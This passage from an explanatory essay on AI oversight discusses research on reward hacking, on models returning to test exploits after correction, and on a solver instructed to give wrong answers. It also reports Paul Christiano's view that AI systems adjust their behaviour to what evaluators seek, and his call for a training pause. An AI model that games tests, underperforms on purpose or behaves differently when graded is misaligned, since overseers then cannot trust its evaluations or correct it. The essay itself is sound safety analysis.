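Heavier penalties did reduce cheating in this example, so patience doesn't make correction useless. But the number of cases caught becomes a worse measure of the number that remain. A corrected model can also return to an exploit quickly, as Beigi and colleagues' model did once they restored the flawed tests.

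Kenton and colleagues obtained a more hopeful result when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers and then trained it as before. Rewarding good work evidently led the model to ignore the instruction, and it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as a model that had never received it. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than an aim acquired in training.

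### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, accepts part of the incremental reply. According to Patel's (2026) introduction to their interview, *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

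A few generations may not be long. Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He also doubts that developers assess risks well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. In his Hinton Lectures the same month, he said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Better graders would then have to evaluate models that can tell when they are being graded.

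Christiano proposes a pause in training larger and smarter models until developers and governments have better safeguards, including the means to slow down later. This matters for the incremental reply because raters could keep improving during a pause while the models they judge stayed the same.
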